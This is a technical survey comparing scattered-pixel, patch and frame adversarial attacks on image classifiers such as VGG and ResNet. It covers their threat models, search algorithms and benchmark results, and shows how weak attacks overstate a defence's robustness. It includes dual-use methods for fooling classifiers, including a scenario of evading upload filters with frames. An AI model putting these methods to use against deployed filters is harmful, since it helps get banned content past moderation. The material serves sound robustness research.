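# Adversarial patches and scattered pixels: two ways to limit a localized attack on an image classifier

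## What may an attacker change under each constraint?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "banana" or "stop sign". The classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which compute a score for every class and output the one with the highest score. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered to make the classifier output a wrong class, although a person would still name the right one. In the best-known form of the attack, every pixel shifts by an amount too small to notice. In a localized attack, the attacker leaves most of the picture alone and changes a small part of it as strongly as the image format permits, so the change is usually visible.

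The size and shape of the change an attacker can make to an image depend on the assumed attacker. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign controls one region of the scene, while someone who edits an image file before uploading it can change any pixel. Researchers express these assumptions as constraints, and two constraints that allow the same number of changed pixels can still leave the attacker with very different options.

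### The classifier and the threat model

An image x has h rows and w columns of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers between 0 and 1 for red, green and blue. The classifier f maps x to K scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Let y be the correct class and δ the attacker's change to x. An untargeted attack succeeds if f predicts any class other than y for x + δ, while a targeted attack succeeds only if f predicts one class t that the attacker picked beforehand. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) uses "threat model" to mean the combination of the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge of the classifier, and the set of allowed changes δ.

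Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker can compute the model's gradients, which show how each score would respond to a small change in each pixel. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) defines more levels, from an attacker who has both the network and its training data down to one who collects pairs of inputs and outputs without choosing the inputs. It also ranks goals, starting with only lowering the classifier's confidence. A comparison of constraints should generally hold the attacker's goal and knowledge fixed. Comparing a targeted black-box patch with an untargeted white-box pixel attack reveals little about patches and pixels, because goal, knowledge and constraint all differ.

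Whatever the shape of the attack, the altered picture must still be valid, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. This requirement barely affects attacks that shift every pixel slightly, but it matters a great deal for localized attacks, which push a few pixels to extremes. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) reports sparse changes that fooled a VGG-16 network, a standard classifier of the time, on almost every image. Clipping the pixel values back into the valid range cut the rate to 13%. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) reports separate results for noise that could leave the range and noise held inside it, and only the second kind corresponds to an image file that anyone could send.

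### Four permitted sets

In a localized attack, the attacker chooses which pixels to change and what values to give them. The set of changed positions is called the attack's support. The constraints below restrict the support in different ways, but all allow any pixel value in the valid range.

Under an L0 constraint the attacker may change at most k pixels, wherever they lie. The number k is the pixel budget, and an attack under this constraint alone is a scattered-pixel attack. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, write the count for a colour image as

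‖δ‖₀ = Σᵢ maxⱼ 1[δᵢⱼ ≠ 0],

where i runs over the pixels and j over the three colour channels. The term in brackets equals 1 if channel j of pixel i has changed and 0 if it has not, so a pixel adds one to the total whether one of its channels changed or all three. The permitted set contains every δ with ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, give a geometric picture of it. Hold all pixels fixed except k of them, and the images one can still reach form a low-dimensional slice through the space of all images. Every choice of k positions gives another slice, and the attacker may search them all.

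A patch attacker gets one block of s by s pixels. The attacker picks its position, which must lie wholly inside the image, and replaces its contents. With a mask m that equals 1 inside the block and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p,

where p holds the new contents and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Replacing pixels and adding δ to them come to the same thing, since any new value is the old value plus some difference. The square is a convention. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, let the mask take any shape, and a disc s pixels wide fits inside an s by s block anyway.

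A frame attacker gets the outermost b rows and columns on each side and nothing else. This band contains hw − (h − 2b)(w − 2b) = 2b(h + w − 2b) pixels. On a 224 by 224 image that makes 892 pixels at width 1, 1,776 at width 2 and 2,652 at width 3. (Croce and colleagues print 1176 for the two-pixel frame, evidently a slip, as their figure for three pixels agrees with the formula.)

The first adversarial frames, introduced in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (Żołna, Zając and colleagues, 2018), were instead added around the outside of the image. A border of width b adds 2b(h + w + 2b) pixels to an h × w image and leaves every original pixel in place, so a count of changed pixels does not apply. Żołna, Zając and colleagues also tried several workarounds for classifiers with a fixed input size. The one called "Occlude" overwrites the border pixels, which is a localized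 change in the sense used here. Shrinking the image to make room for a border is not localized, because resizing alters values throughout the image.

A group-sparse attacker may change pixels in at most g groups from a list fixed in advance, such as all rows and columns or all tiles of 4 by 4 pixels. The other constraints are special cases. If every group is a single pixel, this is the scattered-pixel attack with k = g. If the list contains every s by s block and g = 1, it is the patch attack. A frame of width b is the union of 2b particular rows and 2b particular columns.

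### Counting pixels, counting channels

A colour pixel has three channel values, which papers often call features, and some researchers count changed features instead of changed pixels. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels but 150,528 features. Turning one black pixel white uses one unit of a pixel budget but three units of a feature budget.

Changing k features affects at most k pixels, and changing k pixels affects at most 3k features. The number of changed features doesn't determine the number of changed pixels, since a change to 150 features might alter all three color values of 50 pixels or only the red value of 150 pixels. Croce and colleagues call the two threat models "not directly comparable" and report results for each separately. Percentages are also ambiguous unless the unit is given, because 50 pixels are 0.1% of the pixels in such an image, while 50 features are 0.03% of its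 features.

Papernot and colleagues counted features, but they used grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, where each pixel is one feature. Su and colleagues described each change by five numbers, two for the position and three for the colour, so their one-pixel attack may alter three features.

### How researchers score an attack

The success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal, and researchers normally attack only images that the classifier first got right. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. Robust error is the share it gets wrong, including images it already got wrong without an attack. Success rate and robust error can therefore differ in the same experiment. With 50 scattered pixels against a VGG network, Croce and colleagues had a success rate of 97.6% and a robust error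 of 98.2%. The gap is much larger for weak attacks. If a classifier gets a quarter of clean images wrong, robust error is 25% even when the attack never succeeds.

Some attacks have no fixed budget and look for the fewest pixels they can change to alter the predicted class. Their success rates mean little without the number of pixels changed, and Modas and colleagues report the median share of pixels changed alongside their success rates.

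A universal perturbation is a single change meant to work on many images, while an image-specific attack computes a new change for each one. Certified robustness means there is a proof that no attack within a stated constraint can change a given prediction. A failed attack does not prove this, because a better search might have succeeded.

### Why every patch is also a scattered-pixel attack

An attacker who places a 20 by 20 patch changes at most 400 pixels. The altered image therefore also satisfies the L0 constraint with k = 400, which allows the changed pixels to be next to each other. More generally, any altered image that an attacker can produce with an s by s patch also satisfies the L0 constraint with k = s².

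It follows that the best scattered attack is never weaker than the best patch of the same size. Let L be the quantity the attacker wants to make small, for instance the margin by which the correct class leads its closest rival, which turns negative when the classifier errs. Then

min L over s² scattered pixels ≤ min L over s by s patches,

because the minimum over a larger collection cannot be higher. The argument covers frames too, with k = 2b(h + w − 2b). It does not run backwards. Two pixels in opposite corners of a square image fit into no square patch smaller than the whole image.

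The inequality compares the best attack in each set, which an algorithm may not find. A poor search among scattered pixels can therefore do worse than a good search among patches. The inequality also does not determine how large the advantage of scattered pixels is, and on some images the advantage may be zero. Both attacks must have the same image, classifier and goal. The inequality does not cover a printed patch that has to work wherever it lands, because the set of pixels it covers changes from one photograph to the next.

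An attacker limited to a single block has far fewer choices of which pixels to change than one who can scatter them. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels. In such an image, a 20 by 20 block has 224 − 20 + 1 = 205 possible positions in each direction, hence 205² = 42,025 supports. The scattered attacker can choose any 400 of the 50,176 pixels, which gives C(50,176, 400) supports, a binomial coefficient of about 5 × 10¹⁰¹⁰. Groups fall in between. If the image is divided into 3,136 tiles of 4 by 4 pixels and the attacker chooses 25 of them, again 400 pixels, there are about 10⁶² supports.

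| Constraint | Example on a 224 × 224 image | Most pixels changed | Supports of full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | k = 400 | 400 (0.8%) | more than 10¹⁰¹⁰ |
| Groups | 25 tiles of 4 × 4 | 400 (0.8%) | about 10⁶² |
| Patch | 20 × 20 block | 400 (0.8%) | 42,025 |
| Frame | width 2 | 1,776 (3.5%) | 1 |

The frame in the table has a larger pixel count because no complete frame fits into 400 pixels; even the thinnest has 892.

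A computer can try every position of a patch, but there are too many possible sets of scattered pixels to try them all. Modas and colleagues point out that finding the fewest pixels that fool a classifier is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Practical attacks therefore use approximate searches.

These counts cover only the choice of which pixels to change. Once the support is fixed, the patch attacker and the scattered attacker each have 400 × 3 = 1,200 channel values to set. At 256 levels per channel, that gives roughly 10²⁸⁹⁰ possible contents, far more than the number of scattered supports, so even the patch attacker has many options. Having more supports to choose from also does not make an attack proportionally stronger, since most scattered supports may be useless and the attacker needs only one good one.

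### Where the two lines of work began

Work on scattered-pixel attacks began in 2015, when Papernot and colleagues set out to trace directly how changes in an input affect a network's output. They also set out to show that an attacker who knows the network could use this information to make it classify any handwritten digit as any other chosen digit by altering only a small fraction of the pixels. Their adversarial saliency map ranks pixels by how much changing each one would raise the target class's score while lowering the others. They limited the number of altered pixels because a human viewer would notice too much distortion.

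In 2017, Su and colleagues studied the smallest possible budget, where an attacker may change only one pixel. Earlier work had explored the surroundings of an image by changing all pixels a little. Changing one pixel explores thin slices of the space of images instead, which gave them a different way to study how a network divides up that space. They also regarded a cap on the number of pixels as the most direct way to limit what a viewer might notice. According to them, Narodytska and colleagues had already changed class labels with one pixel, but only as a first step towards an attack on about 30 pixels out of 1,024.

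The other line of work began with physical objects. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with patterns printed on eyeglass frames. According to Brown and colleagues, the glasses could make the wearer pass for a chosen person, but Sharif's group had to make them for one attacker's face and one orientation.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, chose road signs because a car's camera sees them at changing distances and angles and in changing light. They wanted to know whether changes to the sign itself could still mislead a classifier under those conditions. An attacker cannot control the background behind a sign, so the researchers used a mask to confine the changes to the sign's surface. They shaped the mask like graffiti, which most people ignore. Their attack uses several black and white stickers,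 as *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) also notes, so it is closer to the group constraint than to a single patch. In another version, they covered the entire sign with a printed poster.

Brown and colleagues allowed the attacker to make visible changes. They argued that many systems run without a person checking each input, so an attacker may not care whether the change is visible, and that defences against faint changes would miss visible ones. They aimed for a single printable patch that works in any scene, which one person could make and share with others who know nothing about the classifier. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, credits them with introducing the adversarial patch and lists *LaVAN* as concurrent work.

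Karmon and colleagues wanted to probe the blind spots of classifiers, not to design a physical attack. They asked whether a small visible patch could mislead a network without covering any of the main object, which the patch constraint defined above does not require. To meet this further restriction, they placed their image-specific patches near the corners of the picture.

Żołna and colleagues proposed the frame for a different scenario, in which a person uploads forbidden videos and wants to get them past a site's filter without spoiling them for viewers. Unlike a patch, a border around the picture hides none of it. Croce and colleagues later used one random-search framework for scattered pixels, patches and frames, with separate rules for choosing positions and colours in each case.

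## How are the pixels, patches and frames found?

An attacker must find a permitted change to the image that fools the classifier, which means choosing where to make the changes and which colours to use. A frame's position is fixed, so the attacker chooses only its colours. A patch attacker can also search over positions by moving the patch a little at a time. There are far too many possible sets of scattered pixels to search this way, and much of the ingenuity in scattered-pixel attacks goes into choosing which set to change.

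Most of the attacks work by pushing down L, the quantity the attacker wants to make small. For an untargeted attack, Croce and colleagues use the correct class's lead over its closest rival,

L = f_y(x + δ) − max_{r≠y} f_r(x + δ),

where f_r is the score of class r. For a targeted attack on class t they use the cross-entropy,

L = −f_t(x + δ) + log Σᵣ exp f_r(x + δ),

which approaches zero as the score of class t pulls away from all the others.

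### Why a fixed support is easy and a free one is hard

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box method, repeats two steps. It uses the gradient to shift the pixel values a short way in a direction that lowers L, then projects the result by replacing it with the nearest image that the constraint permits.

With a fixed support, each channel value inside the support can be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the others are. Projection is then just clipping, so −0.1 becomes 0 and 1.2 becomes 1. The permitted images form a box, which is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted images contains only permitted images. The search can still get stuck because of how the classifier's scores vary, but not because of the constraint. Croce and colleagues ran this attack on frames, taking 1,000 steps of size 0.05 along the sign of the gradient. Both the targeted and untargeted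 attacks succeeded on every image they tried, with both of their networks.

The set of images allowed by the L0 constraint is not convex. If k = 1, one permitted image might have a changed pixel in the top left corner and another in the bottom right. The image halfway between them has both pixels changed, which exceeds the limit. Any continuous path between the two that stays within the limit passes through the original image, where the attack has achieved nothing. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) lists several attacks built for changes that cover the whole image, and reports that cutting their results down to a few pixels does not work well.

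Croce and Hein nevertheless built a version of PGD for this set, called PGD0. Its projection is exact and cheap. Let u be the image after a gradient step and z the same image with its values clipped to the valid range. For each pixel i they compute

φᵢ = Σⱼ (uᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ)² − Σⱼ (uᵢⱼ − zᵢⱼ)².

The left-hand sum is the squared distance from u if pixel i goes back to its original value, and the right-hand sum is the squared distance if it keeps its new one. The k pixels with the largest φ keep their new values, and the rest go back to their original values.

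A pixel outside the support returns to its original colour after every step, so it accumulates no change. It can enter the support only if a single step gives it a larger φ than a pixel that has been changing for several steps, so the pixels chosen early tend to stay. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, describe PGD0 as very likely to get trapped in local maxima and note that the projection often moves the update well away from the gradient's direction.

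SparseFool, the white-box attack by Modas and colleagues, avoids the discrete set by limiting the sum of the absolute changes (their L1 norm) instead of the number of changed pixels. This limit is convex and favours solutions with few changed pixels, but it does not guarantee them, because a small total can also be spread thinly over many pixels. Croce and Hein therefore class SparseFool as an L1 attack.

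### Propose, test, keep

Sparse-RS does without gradients altogether. It uses random search, a method from the 1960s, in this loop:

1. Choose a support and colours, paste them into the original image and record L.
2. Propose a slightly different support, slightly different colours, or both.
3. Paste the proposal into the original image and query the classifier once.
4. If L has fallen, keep the proposal. Otherwise go back to the previous version.
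5. Repeat until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

A non-convex constraint causes no difficulty here, because the attacker only draws proposals that satisfy it. The attacker needs the classifier's scores but no knowledge of its internals. Croce and colleagues add two rules for all constraints. First, all proposals use the whole budget, because they expect larger changes to reach an error sooner. Second, proposals differ less and less from the current best as the search goes on, much as a gradient method shortens its steps.

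For scattered pixels, the attack starts with k random positions and gives each pixel one of the eight extreme colours, whose red, green and blue values are all either 0 or 1. Each proposal then restores a share α of the changed pixels to their original colours and gives newly chosen extreme colours to the same number of other pixels. With k = 150 and a limit of 10,000 queries, an untargeted attack swaps 22 or 23 pixels at a time during the first 50 queries and two at a time during the last 2,000. Croce and colleagues also tried keeping the swap size constant. With small swaps, the attack succeeded about as often but took more queries, and with very large ones it succeeded less often.

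CornerSearch, an older black-box attack by Croce and Hein, needs far more queries than swapping does. It first tries all eight extreme colours at every pixel, one at a time, and ranks the results, which takes 401,408 queries on a 224 by 224 image. It then combines several of these single changes at random, favouring the highest-ranked ones. With 50 pixels against a VGG network, CornerSearch produced a robust error of 82.0% after about 600,000 queries per image, while Sparse-RS reached 98.2% with at most 10,000. The comparison is a little rough, because CornerSearch needs so many queries that it was tested on only 100 images instead of 500.

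The patch version, Patch-RS, searches for both a position and contents, changing one at a time. In an untargeted attack, it alternates four proposals that recolour part of the patch with one that moves it. On a 224 by 224 image, the moves are random shifts of up to 168 pixels in each direction at first. This limit shrinks steadily to zero, so the position settles while the colours are still changing. The starting patch is black with 1,000 random squares of extreme colours laid over it. Each recolouring paints one more square, which in a 20 by 20 patch is about 13 pixels wide at first and eventually a single pixel. The final adjustments alter only one colour channel of one pixel.

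Patch-RS fooled VGG on 87.8% of images when it recoloured the patch four times for every move, but on only 76.8% when it moved the patch nine times for every recolouring. Evidently, finding a good enough position for a patch takes fewer trials than finding good contents for it.

Frame-RS never changes which pixels it attacks, only their colours. Painting squares works well inside a patch, but a square that has to fit inside a two-pixel frame can be at most two pixels wide. Frame-RS therefore lets the squares stick out of the frame and recolours only the overlap, which gives longer strips along an edge and bent shapes at the corners. On VGG, this raised the success rate of two-pixel frames from 77.8% to 90.2%.

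All of these attacks rely on gradual decreases in L. An attacker who sees only the predicted class can't measure these, because the label changes all at once. SparseEvo, a targeted attack by Vo and colleagues, handles this case by copying colours from a second picture instead of choosing them. The second picture already belongs to the target class, and the attack looks for the fewest pixels to copy from it into the original. Each candidate is a string of bits, one per pixel, where 1 means "copy". The attack keeps a population of these strings, mixes the best with two others, changes some of the 1s to 0s at random, and replaces the worst string with the result if the result is better. In one example, copying 78 of 50,176 pixels made the classifier label a traffic light as a street sign.

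### How many queries random search needs

Croce and colleagues prove a bound for a much simpler classifier than a neural network. It has two classes and a linear score, and every input feature is 0 or 1. Flipping a feature shifts the score by a fixed amount, so the features can be ranked from most to least damaging, and the best attack flips the top k. A white-box attacker reads the ranking off the model. A black-box attacker who measures every feature needs a number of queries proportional to the number of features. Random search can do better if it settles for k features that are good without being the very best:

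E[t_k] < (d − k) k (ln k + 2) / (m − k).

Here d is the number of features and k is the number the attacker may flip. The attacker accepts any k of the m most damaging features, where m is a number larger than k, not a patch mask. The attack takes t_k queries until all k flipped features are among those m, E[t_k] is the average of t_k over the random choices, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof considers the version of the attack that swaps one feature at a time. Suppose i of the k chosen features already belong to the pool. A swap adds another one if it drops one of the k − i bad choices, which has probability (k − i)/k, and picks one of the m − i unused pool members, which has probability (m − i)/(d − k). The average wait for such a swap is one divided by the product of the two. The attack accepts a swap only if the new feature is more damaging than the old one, so it never trades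 a pool member for an outsider and i never falls. Adding up the waits from i = 0 to i = k − 1 gives

E[t_k] = (d − k) k Σᵢ 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)),

and the bound follows from estimating this sum with logarithms.

A 224 by 224 colour image has d = 150,528 features, one for each channel value. With k = 150, finding the 150 most damaging features by random search takes about 37 million queries on average, far more than the 150,528 needed to measure every feature. If any 150 from the top tenth will do, the bound on the average drops to about 10,600. The bound is below 150,528 once the pool of acceptable features exceeds about 1,200, less than 1% of the total. Random search is therefore efficient when many different choices are nearly as good as the best.

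The bound does not establish whether flipping 150 features from the pool is enough to fool the classifier. It also applies only loosely to neural networks. Croce and colleagues note that most modern networks behave like linear models in a small enough neighbourhood of an image, but an attack that turns pixels from black to white quickly leaves that neighbourhood. The bound helps explain why random search can work, but the evidence that it does work comes from experiments. With 50 pixels against VGG, half of the images took 88 queries or fewer.

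### Gradients for scattered pixels and moving patches

PGD0 had left white-box attackers with a poor tool for scattered pixels. Zhong and Liu built a better one by separating the two parts of the search. They write the change as

δ = p ⊙ m,

where p holds a proposed colour change for every pixel in the picture and m is a grid with a 1 at the k pixels that actually change and a 0 everywhere else. The attack raises J, the classifier's cross-entropy loss on the correct class, by adjusting both.

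The colours are the easy half. The only limit on p is that x + p stays between 0 and 1, so ordinary PGD works: step along the sign of the gradient, then clip. The mask is harder because its entries cannot change gradually. Zhong and Liu give each pixel a continuous score c, let the gradient move the scores, and set m to 1 at the k highest. Nudging the scores usually leaves the top k as they were, so the selection step gives no useful gradient. They leave it out of the calculation and use instead

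∇J ⊙ p ⊙ σ′(c),

where ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to δ, and σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid σ, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. The product of ∇J and p estimates how much J would rise if the change stored at a pixel were switched on.

The quality of that estimate depends on the stored change, so Sparse-PGD has two versions. The projected version updates p with ∇J ⊙ m, which improves the colours of only the k selected pixels. The unprojected version uses ∇J ⊙ σ(c), which is nonzero almost everywhere, so it also improves the colours of pixels outside the mask. Zhong and Liu find that the projected version is better at refining a promising mask and the unprojected one is better at discovering new masks, and they run both.

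The mask can still freeze. If it stays the same for three steps and the classifier is still right, the attack draws new random scores. Zhong and Liu measured how much each component contributes on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pictures in ten classes, with k = 20 and a network trained to resist L1 attacks. The network's robust accuracy was 49.4% under PGD0 without restarts. Splitting the change into p and m weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores lowered it to 33.9%, and adding the random restarts lowered it to 18.1%.

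A much simpler method works for patches. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) optimises the patch's position together with its contents, in an attack known as LOAP. As Croce and colleagues describe it, each round takes one gradient step on the contents, then tests whether shifting the patch a few pixels up, down, left or right would raise the classifier's loss, and moves it if so. The position is discrete here as well, but a patch has only four such moves to try, whereas a set of 400 scattered pixels on a 224 by 224 image has about 20 million possible single-pixel swaps. A small shift also leaves most of the area covered by the patch unchanged.

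### Which part each constraint makes hard

Croce and colleagues ran gradient attacks and random search on the same two widely used classifiers, VGG and ResNet-50. The table gives success rates for targeted attacks. The gradient attack is PGD0 for scattered pixels, LOAP for patches and plain PGD for frames.

| Constraint | VGG, gradients | VGG, random search | ResNet, gradients | ResNet, random search |
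|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 scattered pixels | 62.8% | 98.2% | 67.8% | 95.6% |
| 40 × 40 patch | 99.4% | 72.7% | 94.8% | 55.6% |
| Frame of width 3 | 100% | 65.7% | 100% | 88.0% |

The table can be used to compare search methods within a row, but not constraints across rows, because the rows differ widely in the number of pixels and random search had 100,000 queries for scattered pixels against 50,000 for the others. When the pixel positions are fixed or nearly fixed, the attacker has to set thousands of colour values together, and a gradient gives a direction for all of them at once. When the attacker can choose the positions freely, that choice matters more, and swapping pixels at random beat PGD0 by a wide margin.

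Gradients help with patches only if they are exact. When Croce and colleagues made LOAP estimate its gradients from the classifier's outputs, each step took 11 queries, so 10,000 queries allowed about 900 steps. With untargeted 20 by 20 patches on VGG, LOAP's success rate was 55.1% with estimated gradients and 98.3% with exact ones, compared with 87.8% for Patch-RS.

Gradients can also help find the pixels when an attack is free to choose them anywhere in the image. When the limit applied to 150 colour values instead of 150 pixels, a white-box attack called PDPGD had a slightly higher targeted success rate than random search on VGG (92.8% against 90.8%) and a much higher one on ResNet (94.2% against 80.0%). Zhong and Liu later found that Sparse-PGD beat random search on networks trained to resist L1 and L2 attacks, where L2 limits the Euclidean size of the change. Random search remained ahead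 on networks trained against faint changes to every pixel or against sparse attacks. With fewer than about 1,000 steps, Sparse-PGD was well ahead. Zhong and Liu therefore combine both versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS in one test, Sparse-AutoAttack, which counts an image as safe only if all three attacks fail.

### How a weak search makes a classifier look safe

Robust accuracy measured with any attack is only an upper limit on the true value, because a better search may succeed where the attack failed. The size of the gap depends on the search, and for scattered pixels it has often been very large.

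Croce and colleagues compared search methods on the same network, VGG, under two limits. When attacks could change up to 50 pixels, VGG's robust accuracy was 13.0% under PGD0 and 1.8% under Sparse-RS. When they could change up to 50 colour values, it was 56.4% under SparseFool and 7.2% under Sparse-RS.

The gap is most misleading when someone is testing a defence. In adversarial training, a network learns from attacked images so that it will classify them correctly later. Zhong and Liu trained CIFAR-10 networks in this way against different attacks and then measured robust accuracy with k = 20:

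| Trained against | No attack | SparseFool | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD (projected) | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.9% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD0 | 77.5% | 62.8% | 56.0% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Sparse-PGD | 84.5% | 81.2% | 78.0% | 75.9% | 36.2% | 36.2% |

When tested with PGD0 alone, the PGD0-trained network appears to have a robust accuracy of 56.0%, but the true figure is at most 2.4%. SparseFool gives an even higher figure, partly because it has no fixed pixel budget and Zhong and Liu weakened it by cutting its results down to 20 pixels. In a timing test on 1,000 images, PGD0 ran for 750 minutes and projected Sparse-PGD for 42, so too little computing time does not explain why PGD0 failed.

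The bottom row shows that a stronger gradient attack does not remove the problem. The network trained against Sparse-PGD kept 75.9% accuracy under projected Sparse-PGD. Under Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, it kept only 36.2%, though this is still a real gain over zero. Zhong and Liu attribute the gap to gradient masking, where changes that would fool the network still exist but following the gradient no longer leads to them. Training against an attack can cause this because the network learns to defeat that attack's search method.

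Published robustness figures have fallen for the same reason. In 2019 Croce and Hein reported that a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD0 had a robust accuracy of 54.8% under PGD0 and 46.0% under CornerSearch when the attacker could change 10 pixels. Zhong and Liu trained their own network with the same method and measured 66.1% under PGD0 but 15.1% under Sparse-AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues found a similar drop with ABS, a classifier of handwritten digits that Schott and colleagues had designed to resist several kinds of attack. When the attacker could change 12 pixels, its robust accuracy was 69% under the attack its designers used and 45% under Sparse-RS.

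Using a weak attack as a benchmark can also distort research on other attacks. Vo and colleagues treated PGD0 as the best that a white-box attacker could do and reported that SparseEvo achieved comparable success from labels alone. That is impressive for an attacker with so little information, but the results of Croce and colleagues show that white-box attackers can do much better than PGD0.

The figures from Sparse-RS are upper limits too. Zhong and Liu changed its settings and got better results than its designers had, and its success was still rising on some networks when they stopped at 10,000 queries.

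A comparison of patches with scattered pixels can mislead even if every number in it is correct, because the search is harder under some constraints than others. In the targeted tests on VGG, LOAP succeeded on 99.4% of images with a 40 by 40 patch. With 150 scattered pixels, Sparse-RS succeeded on 98.2%, but a white-box attack modelled on the saliency map of Papernot and colleagues succeeded on only 0.4%. Comparing LOAP with the saliency-map attack alone would wrongly suggest that scattered pixels are nearly harmless.

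## How many more pixels does a patch or frame need?

With the same number of pixels, the best scattered attack is always at least as strong as the best patch or frame. An attacker limited to one block or to the border may therefore need more pixels for the same effect, and how many more depends on where the useful pixels are in the image.

### A six by six example

A classifier's lead L is the margin by which the correct class beats its closest rival. Suppose that changing a pixel lowers L by a fixed amount for that pixel, and that these amounts add up. The image is 6 by 6 pixels. Changing any of the nine pixels in both an odd row and an odd column lowers L by 5 points, and changing any of the other 27 lowers it by 1 point. L starts at 19 points.

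An attacker who can choose any four pixels takes four valuable ones, gains 20 points and fools the classifier. Every 2 by 2 patch contains exactly one valuable pixel, so it gains only 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 and fails. A 3 by 3 patch in the top left corner succeeds because it covers four valuable pixels and five ordinary ones, gaining 25. The patch attacker therefore needs nine pixels, compared with four for the scattered attacker. A frame one pixel wide, the thinnest possible, contains 20 pixels, five of them valuable, and gains 40, which is twice what the attacker needs.

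The gap comes entirely from how the valuable pixels are arranged. If all nine formed one 3 by 3 block, a 2 by 2 patch inside it would also gain 20 points, and the patch attacker would need no extra pixels. If instead only the four corners of the grid were worth 5 points each and all other pixels were worth nothing, the scattered attacker would still need four pixels, but the frame attacker would need 20 and the patch attacker would need all 36.

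Suppose a share p of the image's pixels are useful and spread evenly across it. A patch that must cover r useful pixels needs roughly r/p pixels in total, or somewhat fewer if it is well placed, while a scattered attack needs only r. If one pixel in twenty is useful, the patch needs up to about 20 times as many pixels as the scattered attack.

For small changes to an attack, real networks behave almost like sums of this kind. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) examines scattered attacks on 17 networks partway through the search, and compares the effect of swapping one changed pixel for another with the sum of the effects of restoring the old pixel alone and changing the new one alone. The two had a correlation of at least 0.95 on every network. The gradient was much worse at predicting the effect of changing one more pixel. On the five ImageNet networks, the correlation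 between its predictions and the true effects ranged from −0.21 to 0.04.

However, adding up the effects of individual pixels is more likely to be accurate when single pixels are swapped. In a patch, hundreds of neighbouring pixels change together and can form a shape or texture that the network responds to as a whole, so the patch may have a larger effect than the sum of its pixels' separate effects. Only experiments can show how large the difference is.

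### Success rates on the same two networks

Croce and colleagues attacked VGG and ResNet-50 with their random search under all three constraints. They computed a new attack for each ImageNet photograph and used no gradients. The fourth column of the table gives each pixel count as a multiple of the scattered-pixel budget for the same goal.

| Goal | Constraint | Pixels | Multiple | Query limit | VGG | ResNet-50 |
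|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 50 scattered pixels | 50 | 1 | 10,000 | 97.6% | 94.6% |
| Any wrong label | 20 × 20 patch | 400 | 8 | 10,000 | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| Any wrong label | Frame of width 2 | 1,776 | 36 | 10,000 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| One chosen label | 150 scattered pixels | 150 | 1 | 100,000 | 98.2% | 95.6% |
| One chosen label | 40 × 40 patch | 1,600 | 11 | 50,000 | 72.7% | 55.6% |
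| One chosen label | Frame of width 3 | 2,652 | 18 | 50,000 | 65.7% | 88.0% |

The pixel count for the two-pixel frame is the corrected one. It agrees with the paper's range of 3% to 5% of the image for its frames.

In every row, the patch or frame attacker had at least eight times as many pixels as the scattered attacker and still succeeded less often. Chance in the search does not explain the difference, because success rates for patches and frames varied by about 1.5 points at most over five repetitions. The scattered attacks also needed fewer queries. Against VGG, the median number of queries for an untargeted attack was 88 with 50 scattered pixels, 429 with the patch and 763 with the frame. With 150 scattered pixels, the untargeted attack succeeded on every image for both networks, and the median fell to 25 queries on VGG and 49 on ResNet.

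Whether a patch or a frame works better depends on the network as well as the goal. Patches succeeded less often on ResNet than on VGG, while frames succeeded more often on ResNet. In the targeted tests, the patch's success rate was 7 points higher than the frame's on VGG but 32 points lower on ResNet.

The multiples in the table are ratios of pixel budgets that the researchers chose in advance, not of the smallest budgets that would have worked. The success rates alone don't show that patches and frames are weak, because a random search may have missed an effective patch.

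### Constraint or search?

In the targeted tests, the scattered attack had twice as many queries as the others, but the extra queries do not explain its lead. After 20,000 queries, it had already succeeded on about 90% of images on VGG and 80% on ResNet. The patch attack reached 72.7% and 55.6% after its full 50,000 queries.

Much of the remaining difference comes from how well the attacker searches. With exact gradients, untargeted 20 by 20 patches reached 98.3% on VGG, matching 50 scattered pixels, but only 82.2% on ResNet, 12 points short of the scattered attack. So with a good search, using eight times as many pixels made up for keeping them in one block on VGG, but apparently not on ResNet, though a better patch attack might narrow that gap.

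The targeted results give a more consistent ratio. With the best attack that Croce and colleagues tried under each constraint, 40 by 40 patches and 150 scattered pixels came within about a point of each other on both networks. The patches therefore used roughly 11 times as many pixels (1,600 versus 150) to do about as well.

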